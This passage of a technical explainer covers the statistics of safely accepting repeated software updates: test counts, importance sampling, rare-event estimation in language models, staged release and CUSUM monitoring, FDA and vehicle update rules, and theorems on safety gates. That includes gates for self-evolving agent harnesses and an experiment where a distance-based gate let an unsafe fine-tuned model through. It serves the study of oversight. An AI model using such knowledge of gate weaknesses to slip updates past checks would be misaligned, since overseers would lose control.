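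Testing for an average improvement takes far fewer cases. With the shrinking error levels from the earlier section, the number of cases needed to detect a five-point gain rose from 9,500 at the first attempt to only 25,200 at the thousandth. The gain to be detected stays the same size while the allowed chance of error, $\alpha_k$, shrinks. Because the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of cases, the number needed grows with $\ln(1/\alpha_k)$. A bound on failures in use requires showing that the failure probability itself is smaller and smaller, and halving the risk allowed to a version doubles the tests it needs. Both kinds of growth appear in the first derivation, where going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only 25% to the tests per version, but making $p^*$ ten times smaller multiplies them by ten.

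### Fewer, larger updates

The total grows with the number of candidates, so the easiest way to reduce it is to combine changes. If the manufacturer tests ten changes together and releases a version every ten months, it runs ten tests of 18.4 million instead of a hundred. The combined test also covers any interactions between the ten changes.

Batching works only if improvements can wait. It also means that each rejection delays more changes. If each change has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that the tests would find, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of rejection, and one bad change holds up nine good ones. The corrected batch is then a new attempt and needs its own test. If one of the changes repairs a fault that is already causing danger, waiting ten months may add more risk than the extra tests would remove.

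The manufacturer can also limit a new version's exposure by releasing it in stages, as Bishop and colleagues propose for automated vehicles. This helps only if later stages depend on the evidence from earlier ones.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation makes 18.4 million tests practical, but the simulator must be accurate enough to reproduce failures as rare as the ones the claim covers. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, 50,000 simulated scenarios narrow the estimated rate of near misses to between 2.69% and 2.98%, but that range doesn't account for the simulator's bias. The controller's calculation concerns failures with a probability of about one in 20 million, so a simulator that leaves out one surge in a million could miss all of them. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a hazard missing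 from the simulation could be catastrophic.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed. Testers draw dangerous demands more often than they occur in reality, and weight each result by the demand's real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose the controller can fail only on surges above a certain pressure, which make up one in 10,000 real demands. A version with a failure probability of 0.000000054 then fails on 0.054% of these surges. The manufacturer therefore needs about 1,840 tests if it tests only on these surges, instead of 18.4 million.

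This saving holds only if failures don't happen anywhere else. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls the danger *under-coverage*. If the sampling distribution gives too little probability to some failures, their weights become enormous and the estimate can collapse, even though the testers see many more failures than before. Suppose a second kind of failure has a real probability of one in a million, but the test draws it only once in a billion. Its weight of 1,000 makes the estimate correct on average, but a test of 2,000 draws has a 99.9998% chance of never seeing this failure and so leaving it out of the estimate.

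The manufacturer can protect itself by drawing half of its tests from the ordinary profile, but only that half provides evidence about unforeseen failures, and it needs 18.4 million such tests. So importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure foreseen dangers.

The problem is urgent for language models because of their scale. With a billion users, a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that approaches the rare event in steps. It scores the model's internal activations, discards those below a threshold, resamples the survivors and repeats this at a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the conditional probabilities of passing each threshold after passing the previous one. If an event has a probability of one in 100 million and is reached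 in eight steps, with a tenth of the samples surviving each step, 1,000 samples per step would ideally estimate its probability with a relative standard error of about 27%. Direct sampling would need about 1.4 billion samples for the same precision.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that samples only from the original model. It uses the model's internal representations to estimate which unfinished responses are more likely to end in the failure, and regularly shifts sampling effort towards them. In experiments on safety-related tasks, it estimated rare probabilities more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

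Both methods assume that the score rises on the way to a failure, so at the first step they may lose a failure that begins with an ordinary-looking response. They also produce estimates, which can be too low, whereas calculating the total risk requires an upper bound. *Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss function for comparing such methods over many orders of magnitude, since underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time. A low average loss would still not bound the error for the next update.

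### Evidence from before the tests

The bound $m/(en)$ allows for every candidate having the worst possible failure probability. If the manufacturer can show that a candidate has at most a 10% chance of containing any dangerous fault, whatever happened to earlier candidates, the bound for that candidate falls to $0.1m/(en)$. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) call this a fractional defect. With this lower bound, the controller would need 1.84 million tests per version.

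Without tests, a 10% chance of a fault in each version is far too high for a long sequence. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a system with a 90% probability of having no faults has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. For a single system with a lifetime of 10,000 demands, this is as good as showing that its failure probability per demand is at most 0.00001. But a 90% probability that each of a hundred updates has no faults guarantees nothing about the whole sequence. To keep the total risk of failure to 2% on this evidence alone, the manufacturer would have to be 99.98% sure that each version has no faults.

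Such confidence is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo note that one could argue from the developers' earlier products having turned out to be fault-free, or from the verification method being known to catch a high percentage of faults. Both arguments depend on a history nobody can know for certain, because a product with no recorded failures may still contain a fault. They suggest claiming instead that earlier products were very nearly fault-free, and using a tiny failure probability in place of zero. They also warn that following a prescribed development process gives no scientific basis for claiming any particular failure rate.

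Proving that a change can't affect the shutdown function saves more testing. If the manufacturer can prove this for 90 of its 100 updates, it needs only ten full tests, each covering ten months of use, and the total falls to 184 million tests.

The proofs have to be very reliable, however. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one might let through a version that always fails, the 90 proofs could add as much as 9 percentage points to the total risk. A shorter round of tests after each proof removes most of this added risk, because it quickly catches severe faults. Even allowing for a fault that remains until the next full test, on average five months away, 166,000 tests after each proof keep the added risk below 1%. Including the full tests, the whole programme takes about 199 million tests for a total risk of at most 3%.

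### What happens when an assumption is false

Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions that IEC 61508 attaches to a test of a single version. The test demands must follow the same distribution as the real ones, the tests must be independent, and testers must be able to detect any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, with no failures. A protection system in a nuclear plant meets several of these conditions fairly well. It resets between demands, and the correct response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down the reactor.

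It is harder to guarantee that the tests match real demands. Bishop and Povyakalo show that if some class of demands is $S$ times as common in use as in the tests, the upper bound on $p$ can grow by up to a factor of $S$. In their example, 3,000 tests include only six from the rarest class, and the 95% bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If that class grows from 0.2% of real demands to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. This is about a 40-fold increase, while their simple formula for $S$ gives 51. With a factor of 51, the controller could need up to 938 million tests per version instead of 18.4 million.

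They recommend running extra tests on rare classes. In the example, 300 more tests of the rarest class limit the increase to a factor of about 2.2. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, or 50% more tests in all, restores the original bound for any shift of up to ten percentage points. Extra tests help only with classes the testers know about. A class that never appears in the tests makes $S$ infinite. Evidence of fault-freeness is more robust because it still applies when the frequencies change, provided the kinds of demand and the correct responses stay the same.

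The bound still holds when demands in use depend on one another. By the union bound, the chance of a failure within $m$ demands is still at most $mp$, and using $mp$ in the second derivation gives the same $m/(en)$. Dependence between *tests* is much more serious. Salako and Zhao describe how a system's inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. If the controller's rig runs 1,000 similar surges in a row and they all succeed or fail together, 18.4 million tests provide only as much evidence as 18,400 independent ones, and the bound on the total risk exceeds 100%. Restarting the controller and drawing a new surge for each test reduces this problem but slows testing.

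If testers notice only one failure in ten, each version needs ten times as many tests, or 184 million. Overlooked failures raise the number of tests for a single version in the same way. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their calculations for the automated car's monitor don't allow for errors in judging whether it failed. Their invented log records the software version, type of road, weather and speed. These details are useful because a success in one version on a dry city street is weak evidence about another version on a wet motorway.

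A single failure during testing doesn't have to rule out a candidate if the manufacturer plans for it. Repeating the second derivation for a gate that allows at most one failure gives a bound of about $0.84\,m/n$ instead of $0.37\,m/n$, so each version needs 42 million tests. If the failure is dangerous, though, the manufacturer would have to explain why it released a version it knew could fail that way.

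The total risk must also include doubt about the assumptions. The earlier 1% chance of a blind spot in the rig is a single doubt shared by all 100 versions, so it adds at most 1%, and the manufacturer can promise a total of at most 3%. Ten times as many tests would reduce the 2% to 0.2%, but the total would still be 1.2%. Beyond that point, the manufacturer would do better to spend its money on checking the rig.

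## Limiting exposure after release, and the rules regulators apply

Few manufacturers can run 18.4 million tests on every version. Many instead give a new version to a few users first (*staged release*), watch how it performs (*monitoring*), and restore the old version if something goes wrong (*rollback*). These measures can sharply limit how many failures a bad version causes, but they do much less to prevent the first failure.

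### Releasing a version in stages

Suppose the plants using the furnace controller now have a million dangerous surges a month in total. The manufacturer first installs each new version in 1% of the plants for a month, where it encounters 10,000 surges. If it misses none, the manufacturer installs it in all the plants.

A version with a failure probability of 0.000001 passes this first stage with probability $(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000}$, or 99%. It then has a 63% chance of missing at least one surge during its month in all the plants. For a 95% chance of seeing it fail, the first stage would have to last three million surges, which is longer than the full release it is supposed to protect.

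The first stage works much better against very bad versions. The table compares versions over a million demands, both when the manufacturer never reacts to failures and when it withdraws the version at the first failure.

| Failure probability per demand | Chance of passing a first stage of 10,000 | Average failures if use continues | Average failures if use stops at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
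| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0000001 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.095 |

If people stop using each version at its first noticed failure, each bad version causes at most one noticed failure, so 100 updates can cause at most 100. This bound doesn't depend on $p$ or on testing, so it is attractive for failures that people can tolerate one at a time.

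The last column would be the same without stages, since it assumes that the manufacturer can stop all use instantly. Stages matter because stopping takes time. Suppose it takes a day to notice a missed surge and restore the old version. In full use, there are about 33,000 surges a day, so a version with a $p$ of 0.001 misses about 33 more before the rollback is complete. If only 1% of the plants use that version, it misses about 0.33 on average. Stages also help when many copies can fail at the same moment, as they would if a clock counter overflowed in all of them. But if the overflow comes after the last stage, every plant is exposed.

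Unnoticed failures weaken the bound. If operators notice only one missed surge in ten, a bad version that stays in use until they notice a miss will miss ten surges on average. Rollback also has to work, and the old version may be unable to read settings that the new one has changed. Rolling back also brings back any fault that the update repaired. Because the old version then stays in use longer than planned, the manufacturer has to use the larger total bound from the previous section, which covers an incumbent that keeps running.

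### When one failure is already too many

When a single missed surge can destroy a furnace, the relevant risk is the probability of at least one failure. Dividing the same demands into stages doesn't change that probability, because the version is stopped only after it fails.

It may seem cautious to let use double at each stage, so that a version meets 10,000 demands, then another 10,000, then 20,000 and so on. Each new stage is then as long as the whole record before it. If a version has probability $s$ of getting through $n$ demands, the chance that it passes them and then fails within the next $n$ is

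$$s(1-s),$$

which reaches 25% when $s$ is one half. For $n=10{,}000$, this happens when $p$ is about 0.00007. This is the calculation for passing tests and then failing in use, with early use in place of the tests.

To keep this chance below 1% at every stage, a manufacturer could add only about 2.8% to the record so far each time. Getting from 10,000 demands to a million would take about 170 stages, and the risks of the separate stages would still add up. The manufacturer can justify faster growth only with other evidence, such as a well-founded belief that the version has no faults.

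A manufacturer can get evidence without exposure by running the candidate in *shadow mode*. The candidate receives real pressure readings and logs its decisions, but the incumbent controls the valve. This tests the candidate on real demands without letting it put the plants at risk. Shadow mode can't show how operators would react to the new version, though, and the manufacturer still has to work out from the log whether the candidate would have closed the valve in time.

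Another option is to stop a release when warning signs appear. Suppose that any fault that makes the controller miss surges also makes it close the valve dangerously late, and does so a hundred times as often. A version with a $p$ of 0.000001 then has a late closure about once in 10,000 demands, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance of showing one. Waiting for a missed surge would take a hundred times as many demands for the same chance of detection. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption, because a fault that gives no warning would go undetected.

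### Watching for a rise in the failure rate

Late closures may also happen occasionally in a good version, so withdrawing each version after its first late closure would block nearly all updates. The manufacturer needs a rule for distinguishing a rise in the rate of late closures from chance.

A common choice is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose good versions have one late closure a week on average across all the plants, and the manufacturer wants to detect a rise to three. Each week it adds the number of late closures, $x_t$, to a running sum, subtracts 2, and resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative:

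$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-2).$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds each week's count to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the sum to zero if it would be negative. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$. With an allowance of 2 and weekly counts of 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 and 4, the sum is 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5, so a threshold of 3 gives an alarm in the fifth week and a threshold of 5 in the sixth. The sum tends to fall while the rate is normal and rise once it exceeds two a week, so several moderately bad weeks can have the same effect as one terrible week.

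The table shows the average time to an alarm if the weekly counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. The last row is a simpler rule that uses only the current week's count.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 152 weeks | 9.3 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 1,900 weeks | 19.8 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
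| Alarm at five or more in one week | 273 weeks | 19.0 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about twelve times rarer, but a tripled rate then takes two weeks longer to detect and a doubled rate ten weeks longer. The simple rule detects increases about as quickly as the CUSUM with a threshold of 5, but it gives seven times as many false alarms.

With monthly updates, even the faster CUSUM will usually not detect a doubled rate before the next version arrives. If the manufacturer resets the sum at each update, it loses the evidence gathered so far. Carrying the sum over lets it find small deteriorations sooner, but it can then no longer tell from an alarm which update to undo.

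Sometimes the outcome is not known until long after the prediction. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer, made by GRAIL, whose results researchers check against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. An update to such a test could do harm for more than two years before anyone had the complete data to detect it. The test result may also change what patients and doctors do, so the later diagnosis isn't an independent check on the test.

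### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without a further authorisation.

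The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The current edition, from August 2025, calls for the same three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its own authorised plan can face seizure of its products or an injunction.

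The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data or support for another make of scanner. Apple has an authorised plan for the Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the plan lists software modifications that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms.

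The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each change in advance. If a candidate fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the candidate. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is sensible when, for example, a faulty cable has corrupted the data, but it needs oversight because every repeat gives a bad candidate another chance to pass.

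The 2024 edition also has safeguards against bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients. Each update must reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the *original* device's. The sensitivity of a correctly accepted version therefore can't fall below that margin, no matter how many updates came before it.

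Even with both comparisons, sensitivity can fall well below its best level. Suppose the original software detects 90% of deteriorations and the margin is two points in both comparisons. Updates first raise sensitivity to 96%, then the next four each lower it by 1.9 points while reducing false alarms. Every update stays within the margin, and the final sensitivity of 88.4% is within two points of the original but 7.6 points below the best version. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to compare each candidate with every earlier version, as in the stricter policies that Feng and colleagues simulated.

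When another company seeks approval by comparing its product with a device that has been changed under a plan, the law requires it to use the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed device can become the standard for comparison only if the FDA later clears it in a new submission.

Neither comparison limits the total chance of error. The impact assessment should describe the "cumulative impact of implementing all modifications", which covers how the planned changes interact. The 2024 edition contains no recommendation to divide an error budget among updates, so the chance of a false acceptance can grow with each test. Feng made the same criticism of the FDA's first proposal, from 2019, which left the design of the approval rule to manufacturers.

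The risk builds up faster still if the software adapts to each hospital separately, which the FDA is willing to consider. With 500 hospitals, one round of retraining produces 500 candidates. If all of them were bad, a test that passes 5% of bad candidates would let through 25 on average. Each version would also be used on only one hospital's patients, so monitoring would take much longer to reveal its faults.

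The FDA asks manufacturers about many of the practical measures described above. Its questions include how they will track adverse events for different updates, what they will do if harm is more frequent than under earlier versions, and whether they have criteria for rolling back. It also asks what stops developers from learning too much about test data that they use repeatedly. These are example questions in an appendix, which sets no limit on how long detection may take or how many patients may be exposed before an alarm.

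### Software releases for automated vehicles

The main international rule on vehicle updates is United Nations Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must have its system for managing software updates certified at least every three years. It must keep a record of the software in each type of vehicle and check before each update whether the change affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can require more tests. A vehicle must also be able to restore the previous software, or enter a safe state, if an installation fails.

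That last requirement covers an installation that stops partway, but not an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive worse. The regulation applies to each update separately and gives no figure for the probability that a given update, or any update in a series, makes the vehicle more dangerous.

Developers have published their own release procedures. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2025) describes criteria based on experience at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The review is broader than a single statistical test, but it again assesses the remaining risk of putting one new software release candidate on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards.

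The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. The criterion limits a rate, so the expected number of deaths grows with use. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year could meet the criterion and still cause 30 deaths a year.

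The zero-failure formula requires about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that one release meets this rate. That fleet would need just over five weeks to drive those hours. If its operator released new software every month, each version would be replaced before the test was complete.

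## Whether safe updating can continue indefinitely

A manufacturer can keep the total risk from an endless sequence of proposed updates within a finite budget by rejecting all of them, but a useful gate must also keep accepting good ones. Scrivens argues that a gate usually can't do both forever if it judges updates by statistical evidence, but can if it relies on mathematical proof.

Let $f_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts candidate $n$ if the candidate is unsafe, and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens requires

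$$\sum_n f_n<\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_n t_n=\infty.$$

The finite sum leaves a positive chance that no unsafe candidate is ever accepted. If every candidate is safe, the expected number of acceptances grows without limit because the other sum is infinite.

### Why a stricter gate blocks good updates

Suppose the gate measures each candidate once. The measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe candidates and on 1 for safe ones. Scrivens calls the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, the *separation*. If the gate accepts measurements above 2.33, it lets through 1% of unsafe candidates and 9.2% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to 4.75 reduces these rates to one in a million for unsafe candidates and 87 in a million for safe ones.

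The same conflict arises whenever the measurements overlap. Let $R(x)$ be the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a measurement $x$ is for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, gives for any $r>1$

$$t_n\le C f_n^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1r,\qquad C=\big(E[R^r]\big)^{1/r},$$

where $E$ is the average over unsafe candidates. If $C$ is finite and stays the same for every candidate, pushing $f_n$ towards zero also pushes $t_n$ towards zero.

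Scrivens applies this to risks with $f_n\le c/n^p$, where $p$ is above 1. The limit on $t_n$ is then proportional to $1/n^{p\beta}$. If $C$ is finite for some $r$ large enough that $p\beta$ exceeds 1, the $t_n$ also have a finite sum. For example, suppose the separation is 1 and $f_n=0.01/n^2$. With $r=3$, $\beta$ is 2/3, $C$ is about 2.72, and the $t_n$ add up to at most about 0.45. Even if every candidate were safe and the process ran forever, the gate would accept fewer than one candidate on average.

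The proof doesn't cover every sequence with a finite sum. For example, the terms $1/(n\ln^2 n)$ have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than $1/n^p$ for any $p$ above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that both conditions might hold in such cases. They do for the bell curves, because the ratio $t_n/f_n$ grows roughly like $e^{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$, which eventually outgrows any power of $\ln n$. So even in this example, finite risk and endless acceptances are compatible in principle, though the acceptances become extremely rare.

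Another of Scrivens's theorems shows how rare. If the $f_n$ for $N$ candidates must add up to at most $B$, the best gate divides this budget equally. With separation $s$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the $t_n$ can then add up to at most

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+s\big).$$

The table uses $B=1$ and $s=1$ and assumes that every candidate is safe. The last column shows how many independent measurements of each candidate the gate would need to accept half of the candidates.

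| Candidates | Chance of accepting an unsafe one | Most acceptances with one measurement each | Measurements needed to accept half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 14 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 87 | 23 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | about 800 | 50 |

A budget of 1 is very permissive. If every candidate were unsafe and the decisions were independent, the gate would accept at least one with a probability of about 63%. With a budget of 0.01, the gate would accept only about two safe candidates in a million.

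### More evidence for each candidate

The ceiling is low because the gate uses the same amount of evidence for every candidate. Averaging $k$ independent measurements of each candidate multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{k}$. With 23 measurements, the gate accepts 500,000 of a million safe candidates, as many as Scrivens expects from a gate based on proof.

The number of measurements grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, as it did in the section on accepting updates. If $f_n=0.01/[n(n+1)]$ and the gate is to accept half of the safe candidates, it needs 7 measurements for the first candidate, 32 for the thousandth and 59 for the millionth. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold. His theorem doesn't rule this out, because even his version for changing distributions assumes a fixed limit on how well the evidence can distinguish safe candidates from unsafe ones.

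The measurements have to be independent, and "safe" has to mean the same thing for every version. If "safe" instead means an ever smaller probability of failure in use, the number of tests per version grows much faster, as the section on total risk showed.

The actual risk also depends on how many candidates are unsafe, since $f_n$ applies only to those. Suppose 1% of a million candidates are unsafe and the manufacturer will tolerate one bad acceptance on average. It can then set $f_n$ to 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. With one measurement each, the gate accepts about 3,200 safe candidates instead of 87. If the probabilities that successive candidates are unsafe add up to a finite number, the total risk stays finite even with a constant $f_n$. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that they do, because the gate's record doesn't show which accepted candidates were unsafe.

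### When the number of acceptances must be finite

The revised paper by Wu and colleagues proves a limit that holds for every finite error budget, including the slow schedules that Scrivens's proof leaves out. It requires a stronger assumption. Each candidate gets fresh evidence, and the likelihood ratio of that evidence, compared with what a useless candidate would produce, never exceeds a fixed number $C$. If a useless candidate has at most an $\alpha_k$ chance of passing attempt $k$, no candidate can have more than a $C\alpha_k$ chance. Adding up the attempts gives

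$$E[\text{number of acceptances}]\le C\sum_k\alpha_k\le C\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total error budget. The expected number of acceptances is finite, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. The bell curves escape this result because a measurement can in principle be arbitrarily extreme, which leaves the likelihood ratio without an upper limit.

A fixed number of comparisons, each won by one version or the other, satisfies the assumption. Suppose the gate makes at most 50 comparisons per candidate and no candidate wins more than 55% of them, an average gain of 0.10 per comparison. Then $C$ is at most $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. With a 5% budget, the gate accepts at most 5.9 candidates on average, however long it runs.

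With 512 comparisons and no limit on the gain, $C$ is $2^{512}$, so the bound is too loose to usefully predict when acceptances will stop. Wu and colleagues' calculations of the chance of acceptance are more useful. At the fortieth attempt, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 has about a 1% chance of passing their test, and no test limited to 512 comparisons could give it more than a 4% chance. They present the result as a limit on repeated testing in general, but it doesn't apply if the number of comparisons can keep growing.

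### Accepting only versions close to a safe one

Scrivens's alternative gate starts from a version that engineers have shown to be safe with a margin $m$. They also need a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit change in its parameters. The gate accepts any candidate whose parameters are within $m/L$ of the safe version's.

Suppose the furnace controller closes the valve at least 0.2 seconds early on every surge in a fixed list. If engineers can prove that moving its parameters by a distance $d$ delays closure by at most $10d$ seconds, every version within 0.02 of the original is safe on those surges. The gate can check this distance in almost no time, and it never accepts a version that is unsafe on the listed surges. The proof does not cover other surges.

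Scrivens regards this solution as available to verification but not to classification. But a distance check also classifies candidates, using one measurement. It avoids the conflict between $f_n$ and $t_n$ because no unsafe candidate has a distance below the limit, so the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates don't overlap there. That advantage comes from the proof, so any gate that used the same proof would have it too.

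The gate could also accept tiny changes forever while keeping the controller within a fixed distance of one version, so the controller would never become better than the best version within that distance. In one of Scrivens's experiments, 200 accepted steps improved a controller's score by about 3% and used up 95% of the allowed distance.

### What the experiments tested

Scrivens tried the distance check on GPT-2, a small language model, by changing 147,456 parameters added for fine-tuning. He counted a version as safe if its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the starting version's. All 50 random changes within the allowed distance were safe, compared with 92 of 100 beyond it.

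This is weak evidence for a safety guarantee. A model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from random changes and multiplied it by five for caution, so the result isn't a proven limit. The formula $m/L$ would have allowed a distance of about 97, but he capped it at 2.53, half the length of the starting parameter vector, so the test doesn't show that a distance of 97 is safe. By the zero-failure formula, 50 successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such random changes are unsafe. Training may also move the parameters in directions that random changes rarely take.

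In a larger set of experiments, reported in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tried 18 statistical gates on a controller with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both of his conditions, not even a neural network that classified its training examples perfectly. Gates with fixed thresholds were bound to fail, because any constant error rate above zero has an infinite sum. Another gate kept its errors low by rejecting everything after step 42.

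The distance check correctly accepted all 500 candidates, but the changes were about 30 times smaller than those tested with the statistical gates. When Scrivens tested it on changes of the original size, it accepted none. In three other simulations, the separation between safe and unsafe changes was only 0.059 to 0.091. Accepting half of the safe changes there at an error rate of one in a million would take about 2,700 to 6,500 independent measurements per change, if that many were possible.

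Engineers can extend the distance check beyond one small region by working in stages. At each stage they verify the best version reached so far, calculate a new margin and start again from there. For a simulated robot arm, ten stages raised the average reward in all five runs, and in the run that Scrivens shows in detail, the allowed distance grew about tenfold. After he added obstacles, the margin in a typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. This couldn't have happened if the margin and the Lipschitz constant were both correct, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

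A proven constant avoids that danger but can make the steps tiny. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the limit Scrivens describes as provable allowed a distance of only 0.00003, about 770 times smaller than his estimate from experiments.

Scrivens's largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. The distance check accepted 158 of 200 training steps without a safety test. The other 42 steps each triggered a test with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every one. When he used 50 prompts instead, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was still unsafe at the end, with a score of 0.98. He had calculated the allowed distance for the ten-prompt test from a margin of 1.0. If a score of 0.98 counts as unsafe, the real margin was at most 0.02, and the allowed distance was at least 50 times too large.

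An endless series of stages also requires endless verification. If each verification relies on a finite test with the same independent chance of error, the total risk again grows without limit. Proofs can avoid this, but only if any chance of error in them is shared between stages or shrinks fast enough.

Both of Scrivens's papers are preprints from March 2026, and the theory paper mentions journal submission only as a possibility. Two papers on closely related problems, the revised paper by Wu and colleagues and *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, do not cite them.

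### When a system becomes too flexible to learn

Updates can also make a system so flexible that good results on its data become weak evidence that it will perform well on new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; reviewed on OpenReview) studies this problem using the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

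For instance, an agent might predict unwanted shutdowns from the sign of a polynomial in the furnace pressure. Polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. With degree 999, the agent can match any labels for 1,000 different pressures, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its next prediction will be right. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit may keep raising it forever.

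Wang and colleagues prove that learning keeps its usual guarantee if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach through its updates has a bounded VC dimension. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of data, so a system that loses it by breaking this condition may still learn well on real data.

Their gate enforces the condition directly. It accepts a new model only if the model belongs to a family chosen in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$, and its error on a validation set is at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$ lower than the current model's. The validation set is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of *every* model in the family is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. When this holds, each accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

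Because the guarantee covers the whole family at once, the chance of a mistake doesn't grow with the number of updates, and the agent can reuse the validation set. But that set must be large. Ignoring a constant factor, it needs about a million cases when $K$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point.

The number of acceptances is still limited. Suppose the first model has a true error of 10%, the best model in the family has 2%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point. Wang and colleagues' formula then allows at most $(10-2)/1=8$ acceptances. If $\varepsilon$ is also one point and the gate always uses the same validation set, the limit drops to three, because the measured error can fall at most from 11% to 1% and each acceptance lowers it by at least three points.

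### A ceiling that depends on the acceptance rule

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* examines agents that rewrite their *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. It proposes a gate that accepts a candidate only if it gains enough on tasks where the current agent fails and its average change on tasks where the current agent succeeds stays below a limit $d$.

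The average change counts gains as well as losses, but the rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If $J$ is the current agent's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, $Z$ its failure rate and $\varepsilon$ the allowance for evaluation error, the rule can approve a further improvement only while

$$J<1-(1-Z)d-\varepsilon.$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with $d=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the ceiling is a success rate of about 93.3%. An agent at that level can gain at most 6.7 percentage points, all of which the rule sets aside, 4.7 for possible losses and 2 for evaluation error.

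A second rule measures how much each candidate loses on tasks where the current agent succeeds. It can approve a candidate above the old ceiling if the candidate loses little and the evaluation is precise enough. In the proof's example, the candidate closes half the gap between the current reward and 1, and loses nothing elsewhere.

The paper also proves a minimum number of runs that applies to every rule. Let $u=1-J$ be the remaining gap to a perfect reward. Any procedure that rarely approves a worse agent, and approves a better one at least half the time, must run the candidate at least $Z/(10u)$ times on average in the worst case. The theorem assumes that $u$ is at most half of $Z$, so outputs that count as failures must still earn part of the reward. The minimum is small in many practical cases, such as 200 runs when $Z$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 0.0001, but it doubles each time the gap halves.

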